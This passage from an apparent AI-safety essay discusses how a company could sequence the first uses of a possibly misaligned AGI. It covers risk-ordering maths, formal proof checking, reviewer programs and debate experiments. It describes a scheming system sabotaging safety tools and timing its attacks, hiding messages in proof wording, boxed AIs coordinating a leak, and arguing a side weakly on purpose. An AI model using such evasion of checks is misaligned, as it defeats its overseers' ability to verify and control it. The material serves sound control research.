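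A hazard of 0.5 points a month is also very high. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes its figures from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and gave similar figures for other human-made dangers that nobody has yet identified. Together these come to about 8%. Spread evenly over the century, that is less than 0.01 points a month, or about 0.05 points over eight months of work. Natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change add much less.

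At such rates the company would have to hurry only if rival AI projects or an unusually dangerous period raised the hazard far above the century's average. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he also judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The same page records a disagreement from Kenzi Amodei, who cites the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that may explain why no other civilisations are visible in space. If that obstacle lies in humanity's future and is unrelated to AI, waiting is more dangerous than it looks.

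### When protection and speed conflict

The two rules can disagree about a use that reduces the background hazard but is dangerous itself, with one placing it last and the other first. Take three uses, with a background hazard of 0.5 points a month:

| Use | Own risk | Carry-over factor | Months | Monthly hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small checker: a short program that checks the system's code | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
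| Large checker: a program that checks its other output | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Grid defence: protecting hospitals and power grids against hackers | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

Sorting by *d*/(1 − *m*) leaves grid defence until the end. Sorting by hazard removed per month puts it at the start. With only six possible orders, the company can simply calculate them all:

| Order | Risk from the uses | Background risk | Total |
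|---|---|---|---|
| Small checker, grid defence, large checker | 0.95 | 2.40 | 3.35 |
| Small checker, large checker, grid defence | 0.58 | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Large checker, small checker, grid defence | 0.63 | 3.00 | 3.63 |
| Large checker, grid defence, small checker | 1.00 | 2.80 | 3.80 |
| Grid defence, small checker, large checker | 1.70 | 2.20 | 3.90 |
| Grid defence, large checker, small checker | 1.75 | 2.20 | 3.95 |

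Neither rule gives the best order. The small checker is worth a month's delay because it makes grid defence half as dangerous, but the large checker isn't worth another three months.

A scoring system that gives each use one fixed score can't find the right order in general, because the right order of two uses can depend on what came before them. Here, the large checker should precede grid defence without the small checker (3.45 points versus 3.60), but should follow it if the small checker is already running.

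Rothkopf and Smith (1984), in *There are No Undiscovered Priority Index Sequencing Rules*, proved more generally that when independent tasks carry a penalty that grows the later they finish, fixed scores can give the best order for only two types of penalty. One grows linearly with time, and the other follows a certain exponential form. The two rules in this model correspond to these two types. Smith's rule is the linear case, and Lawler and colleagues note that the product-testing problem is equivalent to one with exponential penalties. *Dynamic Recomputation Cannot Extend the Optimality-Range of Priority Indices* adds that recalculating the scores along the way doesn't help with any other type of penalty.

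The company should therefore compare whole orders. Its ten tasks have 3,628,800 possible orders, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. For a longer list, the computer can find the best order for every small set of uses and build up to larger sets. This works because the risk that the next use adds depends on which uses are complete, not on the order in which the company completed them. For twenty uses, the computer would consider about a million sets instead of more than two quintillion orders.

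Some tasks can't begin until others are finished. Suppose the system has to rewrite old code in a form that a checker can read (own risk 0.6, factor 1) before it can build the checker (own risk 0.1, factor 0.3). Considered separately, the rewriting would go last because it doesn't reduce later risk, and the checker would go first. Lawler and colleagues resolve this by joining the two tasks into one whenever no other task has to come between them. The joined task has an own risk of 0.7 and a factor of 0.3, so its ratio is 1.0 and it goes after A and before B in the earlier example. A risky task that doesn't itself reduce later risk can therefore belong early in the order if it makes a protective task possible.

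Joining tasks in this way quickly finds the best order if the requirements form chains or trees, and for some more complicated patterns. For arbitrary requirements the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A list of ten uses is still easy to order, since each requirement only reduces the number of possible orders.

The company could also run several uses at once to save time. Agnetis and colleagues studied tests that several teams can run simultaneously and proved that only a deadline justifies running them that way. The background hazard works like a soft deadline, because each month of delay adds 0.5 points of risk. Running A and B together adds 1.1 points instead of 0.9, because B no longer benefits from A. This is worth doing if it saves a month, provided the copies of the system can't help each other do harm.

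Under a deadline, choices that look sensible can go badly wrong. Agnetis and colleagues give an example with three tests and two time slots, each with room for two tests. Testing stops once the item fails. One test is free, and the item nearly always passes it. Another costs 1, and the item fails it 99 times in 100. The third costs 100, and the item nearly always passes it. A tester who starts with the free test alone, because its ratio is lowest, has to run the other two together and pays about 100 on average. Starting with only the test that costs 1 brings the average down to 2. Similarly, a company that uses scarce time on a harmless use that achieves almost nothing may later have to run a dangerous use alongside the tool that was meant to make it safe.

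### Sabotaged tools

The carry-over factor assumes that a tool works. Suppose there is a chance *s* that the system has sabotaged it, and that a sabotaged tool does nothing, so that its factor is 1. The average factor is then

(1 − s)m + s = m + s(1 − m).

This shrinks the tool's protection, 1 − *m*, to (1 − *s*) times its former size, which raises its ratio. If *s* is one half, B's ratio rises from 1.67 to 3.33. If *s* is more than two thirds, B's ratio exceeds C's ratio of 5, and B should come after C. But if C is just as likely to be sabotaged, both ratios rise by the same factor and their order stays the same. The company gains most from an early tool that is hard to sabotage, even if a stronger tool with harder-to-see faults is available.

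A sabotaged checking program could also increase the later risks by giving people false confidence. If it doubles them, B's average factor is 0.4(1 − *s*) + 2*s*, which reaches 1 when *s* is 37.5%. Above that, the company would be safer without B. People can raise this threshold by keeping their other precautions until they have independent reasons to trust the program.

### One unknown behind all the risks

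Even with this correction, the calculation can be badly wrong because it treats sabotage and the danger of later uses as independent. Both depend mainly on whether the system is misaligned.

Suppose the final step's 20 points come, as the laboratory's did earlier, from a 50% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance of catastrophe if the system is misaligned. Suppose too that a misaligned system would always sabotage B and an aligned system never would. The final step then stays at 20 points, because B works only if the system is aligned, and in that case there was no danger to remove. Using the corrected factor, which is 0.7 when the chance of sabotage is one half, would wrongly give 14 points.

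The simple correction would still rank B ahead of C, because one half is less than two thirds. But if C's tests work equally well whoever devised them, perhaps because people can check them mechanically, C lowers the risk of the final step from 20 points to 18, while B achieves nothing and adds a full point of risk. The relevant figure is the chance of sabotage *if the system is misaligned*, because nearly all the later risk comes from that case.

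The company can deal with this by calculating each order's total twice, once with numbers for an aligned system and once with numbers for a misaligned one. It then weights the two totals by how likely it thinks each case is. Neither ratio gives the best order for the weighted total, but the company can still find it by comparing all the orders.

Evidence has the same weakness. A harmless task that would expose one misaligned system in four in effect multiplies the risk by 0.75. Two such tasks would lower a risk of 20 points to about 11 if they caught misaligned systems independently, but only to 15 if the second caught only systems that the first would have caught.

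The same difficulty arises in research on product testing. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews twenty years of this research and reports that the simple ratio rule requires independent test results. If the results can depend on each other in any way, finding the cheapest sequence is NP-complete, but a fast method can find one that costs at most four times the minimum. The company's case is easier because the dependence comes mostly from one yes-or-no fact.

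Ünlüyurt also distinguishes fixed sequences from adaptive strategies, which choose each test based on earlier results. If the company would halt everything at the first sign of misalignment, a fixed order works as well as an adaptive one, because the company reaches each later use only if it has seen no such sign in the earlier ones. If it would respond to a suspicious result by narrowing some uses and dropping others, it needs an adaptive strategy. For some complicated systems, the best fixed sequence costs many times more than the best adaptive one.

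A *scheming* system, one that behaves well to get a better opportunity later, causes a problem that neither separate totals nor branching plans solve. Unlike a faulty part, a scheming system would choose when to act, so each use's own risk depends on what the system expects to come next.

Suppose a misaligned system's attempt to cause a catastrophe would have a 5% chance of succeeding through faulty code, 10% through a vaccine and 40% through the laboratory. If it tried at every opportunity, the combined chance would be about 49%. If it expected a failed attempt to expose it, it would try only once, in the laboratory, and the chance would be 40%. Cancelling the code and vaccine tasks would then leave the risk unchanged.

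Against such a system, the company has to reduce the largest opportunity before the system reaches it. The system then has a reason to sabotage the safeguard that would reduce it, or to act before the safeguard is ready. The period just before a strong safeguard can therefore be more dangerous than the uses scheduled in it would be on their own. The company can lower that danger by scheduling only uses that could do little harm at worst until the safeguard is in place, and by not telling the system the schedule. If the safeguard then cuts the laboratory's 40% to 8%, the vaccine's 10% becomes the largest opportunity, and further work on the laboratory does not lower the risk until the company has reduced the vaccine's figure too.

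## First uses: results that a machine can check

Until a strong safeguard is in place, the company wants uses that could do little harm even if the system is hostile. Two of its ten tasks come close: proving a mathematical conjecture, and making an existing program faster without changing what it does. In both, people can state exactly what they want before the system starts, and a small program can then check the answer. The company doesn't have to trust the system as long as it can trust that program and its own statement of the task.

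*Provably safe systems* (2023) gives the main argument for this kind of use. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false mathematical statement. People can also check its proofs on cheap, reliable hardware, whether or not the system is aligned.

### From a statement to an accepted proof

A *formal proof* is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, an assumption of the theorem, or a consequence of earlier statements under a fixed rule. A *proof checker* is a program that checks whether every statement obeys the rules. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program or result must satisfy. For a theorem, the specification is the theorem and the definitions it uses.

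Suppose the company wants a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. People first write the specification. A whole number *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*, and the theorem is that *a* + *b* is even whenever *a* and *b* are. The system then sends this to the checker:

1. *a* = 2*k*, because *a* is even.
2. *b* = 2*m*, because *b* is even.
3. *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m*, from lines 1 and 2.
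4. 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), by the distributive law.
5. *a* + *b* is even, from lines 3 and 4 and the definition.

The checker compares each line with the rule it cites. If line 4 ended in 2*km*, the checker would reject the proof, because the distributive law doesn't give that result. The checker accepts the proof if every line follows and the last one matches the theorem in the specification.

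Mathematicians do this at a much larger scale in *Lean*, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the finished proof. If the kernel works correctly, it rejects any proof that contains a mistake, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

Checking a proof is far easier than searching for one. The time needed to check a proof grows roughly in proportion to its length, but the number of possible proofs doubles with every added binary digit, so there are about 10³⁰ candidates with 100 binary digits.

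A hostile system can't make a working checker accept a theorem without a proof, but it can withhold a proof it has found. People can therefore trust that an accepted theorem is true, but they can infer very little when the system fails to produce a proof, because the theorem may be false or too hard to prove, or the system may be holding back.

### Getting answers from a hostile system

Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagines a genie that is much cleverer than all human scientists together and wants to destroy civilisation. It sits in a bottle and can communicate only through a filter. It wants the bottle's owner to send it home, rather than destroy it, even more than it wants to destroy civilisation. The owner can also summon as many new genies as necessary.

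Christiano's filter reports only whether a proof is valid and withholds the proof itself, because even a valid proof might contain a threat or a trick. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the genie can't send a message through its timing. The genie can then cause only two outcomes, and the owner can think both through beforehand.

If the owner needs the proof itself, Christiano proposes to recover it piece by piece:

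1. Ask a genie for a proof of length one. Send it home if it succeeds and destroy it if it fails.
2. Ask a new genie for a proof of length two, and continue until one succeeds.
3. Ask further genies whether a proof of that length can begin with 0, or else with 1.
4. Fix that digit and find the next one in the same way.

The owner ends up with the shortest proof the genies could find, or the first alphabetically if there are several, so no genie picks it. A quicker version would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. The owner finds the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. The owner then adds random conditions, each of which excludes about half of the remaining proofs, and uses another 40 questions or so to find how many conditions leave just one. The last genie sends the whole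 proof, but only one proof has the right length and meets all the conditions.

The scheme works only if each genie puts its own release first. Readers of the post objected that the genies could follow a common plan without communicating. Each would supply only proofs that contained the same harmful message. The owner would destroy some of them, but a later one would get the message out, and a system that gains enough from controlling the world might accept the risk of being destroyed. Christiano defended the scheme at first but later added that it "doesn't work at all".

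This criticism does not apply to the filter that reports only a verdict, since the worst a genie can do with it is refuse. It does rule out getting a long answer from a hostile system while preventing the system from choosing which answer to give. The company should therefore rate asking for a proof and seeing only the verdict as a separate use from asking for a proof and reading it.

The *Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle* keeps the filter but drops the genies' incentives. It is named after Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, the system sends a proof to a checker, and the checker outputs 1 or 0 before thermite destroys it. The design comes at the end of an argument in which one side keeps narrowing an AI's output to answer a sceptic's worries. The sceptic finally concedes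 that the design might be safe, but objects that it is now useless.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes making such a system more useful through *interactive proofs*, in which the checker asks random questions instead of reading a fixed text. Suppose the system claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, renames its points at random, and asks the system which one it was. A capable system will always answer correctly if the networks differ, but it can only guess if they are the same, and its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Interactive proofs can settle some claims that have no known short written proof. But people still learn only a yes or no, and one reader objected that this would show that a problem has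 a solution without revealing it.

### Rewriting code without changing what it does

In Barstad's example, the company gets a usable product. The system rewrites a program to make it faster or easier to read, and supplies a proof that the new version gives the same output as the old one for every input. People can devise the rules that these proofs may use or have the system suggest them, but each rule should make intuitive sense. People and other AI systems then look for counterexamples, pairs of programs that the rules "prove" identical but that behave differently.

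Suppose one of the company's programs adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, and the system replaces the loop with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both give 0 when *n* is 0. If they agree for some *n*, the loop's next step adds *n* + 1, and

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2,

which is the formula's value for the next number. The two versions therefore agree for every *n*. For a billion numbers, the new version replaces a billion additions with a single short calculation.

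This proof is correct for whole numbers but may be wrong for the company's computer. Many programs store a number in 32 binary digits, so the largest number they can hold is 4,294,967,295. When *n* is 65,536, the right answer is 2,147,516,416, which fits. But the formula multiplies 65,536 by 65,537 before halving, and the product, 4,295,032,832, doesn't fit. The computer drops the extra binary digit and returns 32,768. The two programs agree on every input up to 65,535, so tests on small numbers wouldn't reveal the fault. If the specification had described 32-bit numbers, the system couldn't have proved that the programs were the same.

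Two programs can also give identical outputs while using very different amounts of time or memory. Barstad therefore wants the search for counterexamples to include undisclosed differences in how programs use the computer. He also suggests proving exactly how two programs differ, for example that they agree on every input except one. This would help the company repair a fault without changing anything else.

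A more ambitious programme, which researchers named *guaranteed safe AI* in 2024, extends the method to actions in the physical world. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an AI's output meets the specification within the model. *Provably safe systems* had already argued that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely, and can require an AI to prove that its recommended actions stay within set limits.

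That claim is much more plausible for digital systems than for social ones. People designed programming languages, so they can describe exactly what a program will do. To prove that a vaccine is safe, the company would need a model of human biology that is accurate wherever it matters. If the model were inaccurate, the company could still approve a dangerous vaccine on the basis of a perfect proof. To prove that advice to its board is safe, it would need a model of its competitors and the board members.

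ARIA, a British public research funder, supports such work under the name Safeguarded AI. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) expects a new mathematical theory of systems to play a large role in it, which suggests that in August 2025 the researchers were still developing the language for their models. The best-known AI proofs of 2026 are in pure mathematics, which doesn't require a model of the outside world.

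### What AI systems proved in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. By August, its models could do part of the checking. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results that an early version of GPT-6 Astra found on ten long-standing problems. People used the model to write up the arguments, and the model then translated them into Lean. Finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to the text OpenAI published with the results, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

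Lean can't show whether a result is new. According to experts cited by Scientific American, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Ten successes also don't establish a success rate. Willison (2026) said that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it spent money on without finding a solution.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The effort used many agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing.

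The next release needed far fewer resources for each result. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that a single agent with a single prompt produced nearly all of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group came from one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result.

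Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, which is a lower limit on the share with faults because outside experts had barely started reading.

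The experts' reading shows how much work a machine check saves. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

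In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory central to particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the committee wants to be convinced of the proof before releasing it. People are therefore doing the checking, which a company with a possibly misaligned AGI hopes to avoid in its first uses. A system that writes a thousand pages for a few experts has far more freedom in what it outputs than one that sends a proof to a machine checker.

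Skill at writing Lean proofs should also help with software, because Lean is a programming language in which people can state and prove facts about programs. But success in mathematics doesn't show that a system can verify a large piece of software. A famous conjecture often fits into a few lines, while a full specification of an operating system can run to thousands, and people have to get all of them right.

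### When a valid proof is not enough

A specification can omit something that matters. If the company requires only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input, and even then it would allow a program that takes a century to run, because it sets no time limit. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. A reader of *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* quotes the view that finding the right specification is one of the biggest challenges in formal methods, and adds that this work seems hard to hand over to an unfriendly AI.

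According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a related problem with the Navier–Stokes result, where the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the mismatch is probably harmless, but a mathematician who carefully reads the paper is not reading the argument that Lean checked.

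The company can test a specification before giving it to the system. People can write deliberately bad programs, such as one that returns an empty list, and check that the specification excludes them. Two people can also write specifications separately and have the system prove that they are equivalent. If it can't, they should look for a difference. Even if it can, both people may have forgotten the same thing.

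A flaw in the checker could let a false proof through. One reader of Christiano's post first assumed that good software contains one error per million lines, which would give a short checker a 99.9% chance of having no errors. After seeing evidence, the reader changed the estimate to one per 10,000 lines, which gives a 1,000-line checker roughly a 10% chance of containing at least one error. Most errors would do no harm, but a hostile system would look for one that did. The company can require every proof to pass two checkers, written by different people in different languages, so that a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each.

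Another reader argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure checker impossible. The theorem shows that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved within a given set of axioms, which limits programs that search for proofs. But a checker only has to examine a proof it is given, and Gödel's argument assumes that this is possible.

Even a correct proof can carry a hidden message, because the system chooses how to word it. If it can choose between two equivalent wordings at 200 points in a proof, it can hide 200 binary digits, enough for a message of 25 letters. The company can prevent much of this by automatically renaming variables and putting the steps in a standard order, and nearly all of it by showing people only whether the proof passed the check.

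Programs have the same problem when their specification allows several outputs. A program that sorts customers by age can usually put two customers of the same age in either order, and that order could carry information. Rewriting an existing program is safer in this respect than writing one from scratch, because the old program already determines the output for every input. The new code's wording and running time can still vary, so the company should strip the comments and limit how long the program can run.

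True results can also be dangerous. Shortly before OpenAI's August release, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses, spending $100,000 on the model's output, as Willison notes. A correct proof that a common encryption method is weak could help anyone who wants to break it. One of OpenAI's October results is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that there is a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Such a disproof would normally contain a faster algorithm, and the people who asked for the disproof may not know all of the algorithm's uses.

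Taking away the system's choice of answer doesn't help if most valid answers are harmful. Christiano gives the example of a world where almost all cures for cancer also wipe out humanity. The company therefore has to rate the danger of each question before asking it, assuming that the answer will be correct and will eventually become public.

### Are these uses too weak to matter?

The sceptic complains that people rarely know exactly which theorem to ask the provability oracle about. Researchers on AI alignment spend most of their time working out what to prove. If people had had such an oracle from the beginning, some fields of mathematics might be decades ahead, but alignment research might be only a week or a month ahead. The system could suggest theorems itself, but that would give it ample opportunity to influence how people design later AI systems.

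Developers can open that channel without paying much attention to it. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in its October release, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on this point.

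For isolated conjectures, the sceptic is largely right. The company has no safety reason to prove one early if the result doesn't make any later use safer. For software and some applied mathematics, the complaint is much weaker:

- A proof that computers in a test can reach only certain machines would cover indirect routes that people overlook. A complete check of the network's connections would have revealed the indirect route to the internet in OpenAI's July incident, though not faults in the code of the service that provided it.
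- Barstad suggests verifying as much as possible of the operating system, processor and memory of the computers that run the AGI. This would make every later use that relies on isolation less dangerous.
- Faster code with proven behaviour would let the company run more tests in the same time, and more readable code would let its staff find more faults.
- A verified proof checker would let the company accept longer proofs with more confidence, and the same methods could make reviewer programs more reliable.
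- Verified software for hospitals and power grids would reduce the background hazard once somebody installed it.

A use with a very low own risk can be worth including even if its benefit is small. In the earlier example with uses A, B and C, the total risk was 6.82 points. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we add verified isolation software with an own risk of 0.05 points and a carry-over factor of 0.7. Its ratio is 0.17, so it goes first, and the total falls to 4.82. If the factor is only 0.95, the software should come after A, and the total still falls slightly, to about 6.5.

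Machine-checked tools are also less exposed to the sabotage that made the carry-over factors unreliable. If the specification and the proof checker are sound, the system can't sabotage a verified tool in any way the specification covers. It can still refuse to supply the tool, but then the company knows it doesn't have one and can keep its other precautions.

None of this would stop a careless rival from building a dangerous AI. Whether people could check a result that would stop one is a separate dispute. A more immediate limit is how fast people can write specifications and confirm that they match what was intended. OpenAI's model formalised and verified its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Four weeks after the announcement, the Cambridge team found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper.

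## Using the system to build tools for checking its work

A machine can check an answer only if people can specify what they want, and for most of the company's ten tasks they can't do so completely. For example, nobody can list every form that a fault in the company's software might take. In his three-essay series *AGI-assisted Alignment*, Barstad proposes using the system to help narrow this gap. People ask the system for small programs that help with checking, test those programs before relying on them, and then use them on work that was previously too hard to check.

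A *reviewer program* is a narrow program that checks the output of a stronger system and can itself be inspected. Most of Barstad's techniques aim to make it hard for the system to hide a flaw in a reviewer program.

### Asking for a program instead of an answer

In Barstad's simplest example, people ask the system for a program that finds good chess moves. If they asked for a move directly, the system would supply one with a convincing explanation. When it writes a program, it doesn't know which positions people will enter, so it can't easily plan a bad move for one particular game. People can also read the program and play it against other chess programs.

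He calls such a program a *generator*, because it produces answers to a whole class of questions. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, he also suggests asking another copy of the system the question directly, with neither copy knowing about the other request. If the two answers disagree, people know that something is wrong without having to judge either one on its merits.

A chess program is easy to test because every game has a result. People can test a physics simulator against experiments whose results the system hasn't seen. They have no results to test against for events that have never happened, so asking the system for a generator helps them less in those cases.

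In his second essay, Barstad asks for programs that are specialised, transparent and verifiable. Each would handle one kind of input in a fixed format. Its code would be split into modules that people can understand one at a time. Any part that people can't read, such as a neural network, would have a limited job and little influence on the rest. He argues that the narrower the program, the more suspicious it would be if a superintelligence couldn't prove that it works.

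Barstad's imaginary friend objects that a program could pass every check and still misbehave in rare cases. Barstad treats this as an open question, but suggests several ways to make it harder for such a program to pass. A calculator with special circuitry for 237 + 418 would look odd, because the general method already handles that sum. People can therefore ask for the shortest program that does the job, and use other programs to look for code that affects only a few inputs. They can also have one program translate the code into a plain description and another translate the description back into code. If the new code behaves differently from the original, the description left something out.

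Barstad also wants to score code for readability, so that people can choose the clearest of several versions. A crude score might count lines and nested conditions, but a hostile system could write code that scores well and still misleads its readers. Testing whether programmers who have read the code can predict its output on new inputs is slower but harder to cheat.

### From request to accepted program

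Suppose the company wants a program that finds *rare triggers*, conditions that almost no input meets but that change what the code does when one does. Random tests would almost certainly miss them. With invented numbers, the work could go like this:

1. Staff write the specification. The program reads code in one simple language and returns line numbers with a verdict of "clear", "suspicious" or "unsure". No program can settle this question for all possible code, so the company accepts "unsure" as a verdict and treats it like "suspicious".
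2. Staff prepare 300 test programs, hide a rare trigger in 100 of them, and keep the whole set from the system.
3. Two separate copies of the AGI and another developer's AI each write a candidate of at most 500 lines. A staff programmer writes a cruder one.
4. One of the AGI's candidates misses nine triggers, and the company drops it. The other catches all 100 and wrongly flags 12 clean programs.
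5. Staff run the remaining candidates on 50,000 of the company's own programs and on each other's code. The verdicts differ in 31 cases. Most are false alarms, but two are triggers that the AGI's candidate missed because each was split across two functions.
6. The company adds triggers of this kind to its tests and requests a revision. Fresh copies of the AGI and the other developer's AI then try to write triggers that the revised program misses. Anyone can confirm a success by running the code.
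7. Once these attacks stop succeeding, programmers who are new to the code read it and predict its verdicts on fifty unfamiliar programs. They do well, and the company accepts the program. It can reject code but can't approve any.

The restriction in the last step limits the damage a sabotaged program can do. The program could still waste people's time with false alarms or let through code that would have got through anyway. The remaining danger is that staff trust the program too much, so they should keep reading the code as carefully as before.

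Catching all 100 planted triggers is limited evidence that the program is reliable. A program that misses 3% of triggers would still catch all 100 about one time in twenty, so the result supports a reliability of at least roughly 97%, with 95% confidence. The test also covers only the kinds of trigger that staff thought of. The attacks in step 6 widen that range, but a misaligned AGI could withhold its best attack, so the other developer's AI also takes part.

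The company needs a separate carry-over factor for each pair of tool and later use, instead of the single factor per tool in the earlier calculation. If sabotaged code accounts for 60% of the risk of a later use, and the accepted program catches 80% of such sabotage, the factor for that use is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.52. For advising the board, the program's factor is close to 1, because hardly any of the danger comes through code.

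Barstad's feedback loop starts once the company has a trigger finder. The company can then accept longer programs from the system, such as one that compares code with its written description. That program then helps people check a simulator or a larger reviewer program.

### Networks of small arguments

Some claims can't be tested by running a program, such as a claim by the system that a computer design gives data no route to the internet. Barstad's third essay, *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* (2022), proposes that the system support such a claim with a network of small arguments. Each piece is either an assumption or a single step from assumptions to a conclusion, which other steps can use.

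The premises of one step might be that a module receives only line numbers, and that it can send out only what it receives or computes from it. The conclusion would be that the module can't send out the text of the code. An assessor judges whether this conclusion follows, preferably without knowing what the whole argument is about. Barstad expects that carefully assessing one step could take an hour or more, so people could never assess a network of thousands of steps. He would have programs predict how particular assessors would answer, and check the predictions against real answers on a small sample of steps.

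A scoring function combines these predictions into a score for the whole network. It might also deduct points for ambiguous terms or long chains of reasoning, and allow only a few fixed forms of argument. Barstad checks whether a high score means anything by testing for *wiggle room*. People ask for one network arguing that the design is safe and another arguing that it isn't. If both score highly, the scoring function can't distinguish true conclusions from persuasive arguments for false ones on this question. People can discover this without knowing which network is wrong.

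A scoring function that favoured one conclusion would pass this test, because only one side could score highly. Barstad would therefore limit what the system can propose when it helps design the function. Assessors would answer only approved questions, and the part of the function that scores a single step would have no access to the rest of the network.

A more serious weakness is that the test works only if the system tries equally hard on both sides, and Barstad leaves open how to ensure this. A misaligned system that wanted people to trust an unsafe design could argue well that it is safe and deliberately argue badly that it isn't. People would see no wiggle room and accept the wrong conclusion. Having a different AI argue the other side helps, provided it is about as capable. Barstad also concedes that he makes a large assumption by relying on accurate predictions of human assessors.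 His networks remain a proposal, but researchers have tested debate, a related idea, many times.

### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and each side gains only what the other loses. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the winning strategy. The judge hears only the points that the debaters contest, whereas an argument network has to cover everything. Barstad cites the original proposal's warning that a debate isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge's opinion at the end.

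In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

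This is decent evidence that an opponent helps people resist a persuasive AI. But judges who are wrong 42% of the time can't be trusted to approve a reviewer program on which everything else depends. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference is not statistically significant, so it is weak support for the claim.

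In most settings, debate didn't improve AI judges' accuracy the way it improved humans', although the AI judges started out much more accurate. Without an induced belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. A company that wants to save staff time by having a weaker AI judge the debates therefore can't assume the human result applies.

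Debate may be more useful for training than for settling single questions. Developers often train a model on scores from an AI judge, and the model may learn to get high scores without giving better answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), accuracy eventually collapsed under ordinary training with an AI judge but held up when models trained by debating each other. This benefit matters most on questions where nobody has the right answers, because nobody can see when a model starts to cheat. The paper does not show that the benefit extends to such questions, and accuracy under debate training levelled off below what training on checkable answers achieved.

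*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests an arrangement closer to the company's review of code. The judge sees a problem and a proposed answer, and in a debate also sees a critic's case, which helps the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) is also encouraging, although its questions were subjective, so being more persuasive did not mean being right.

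### Many bounded services

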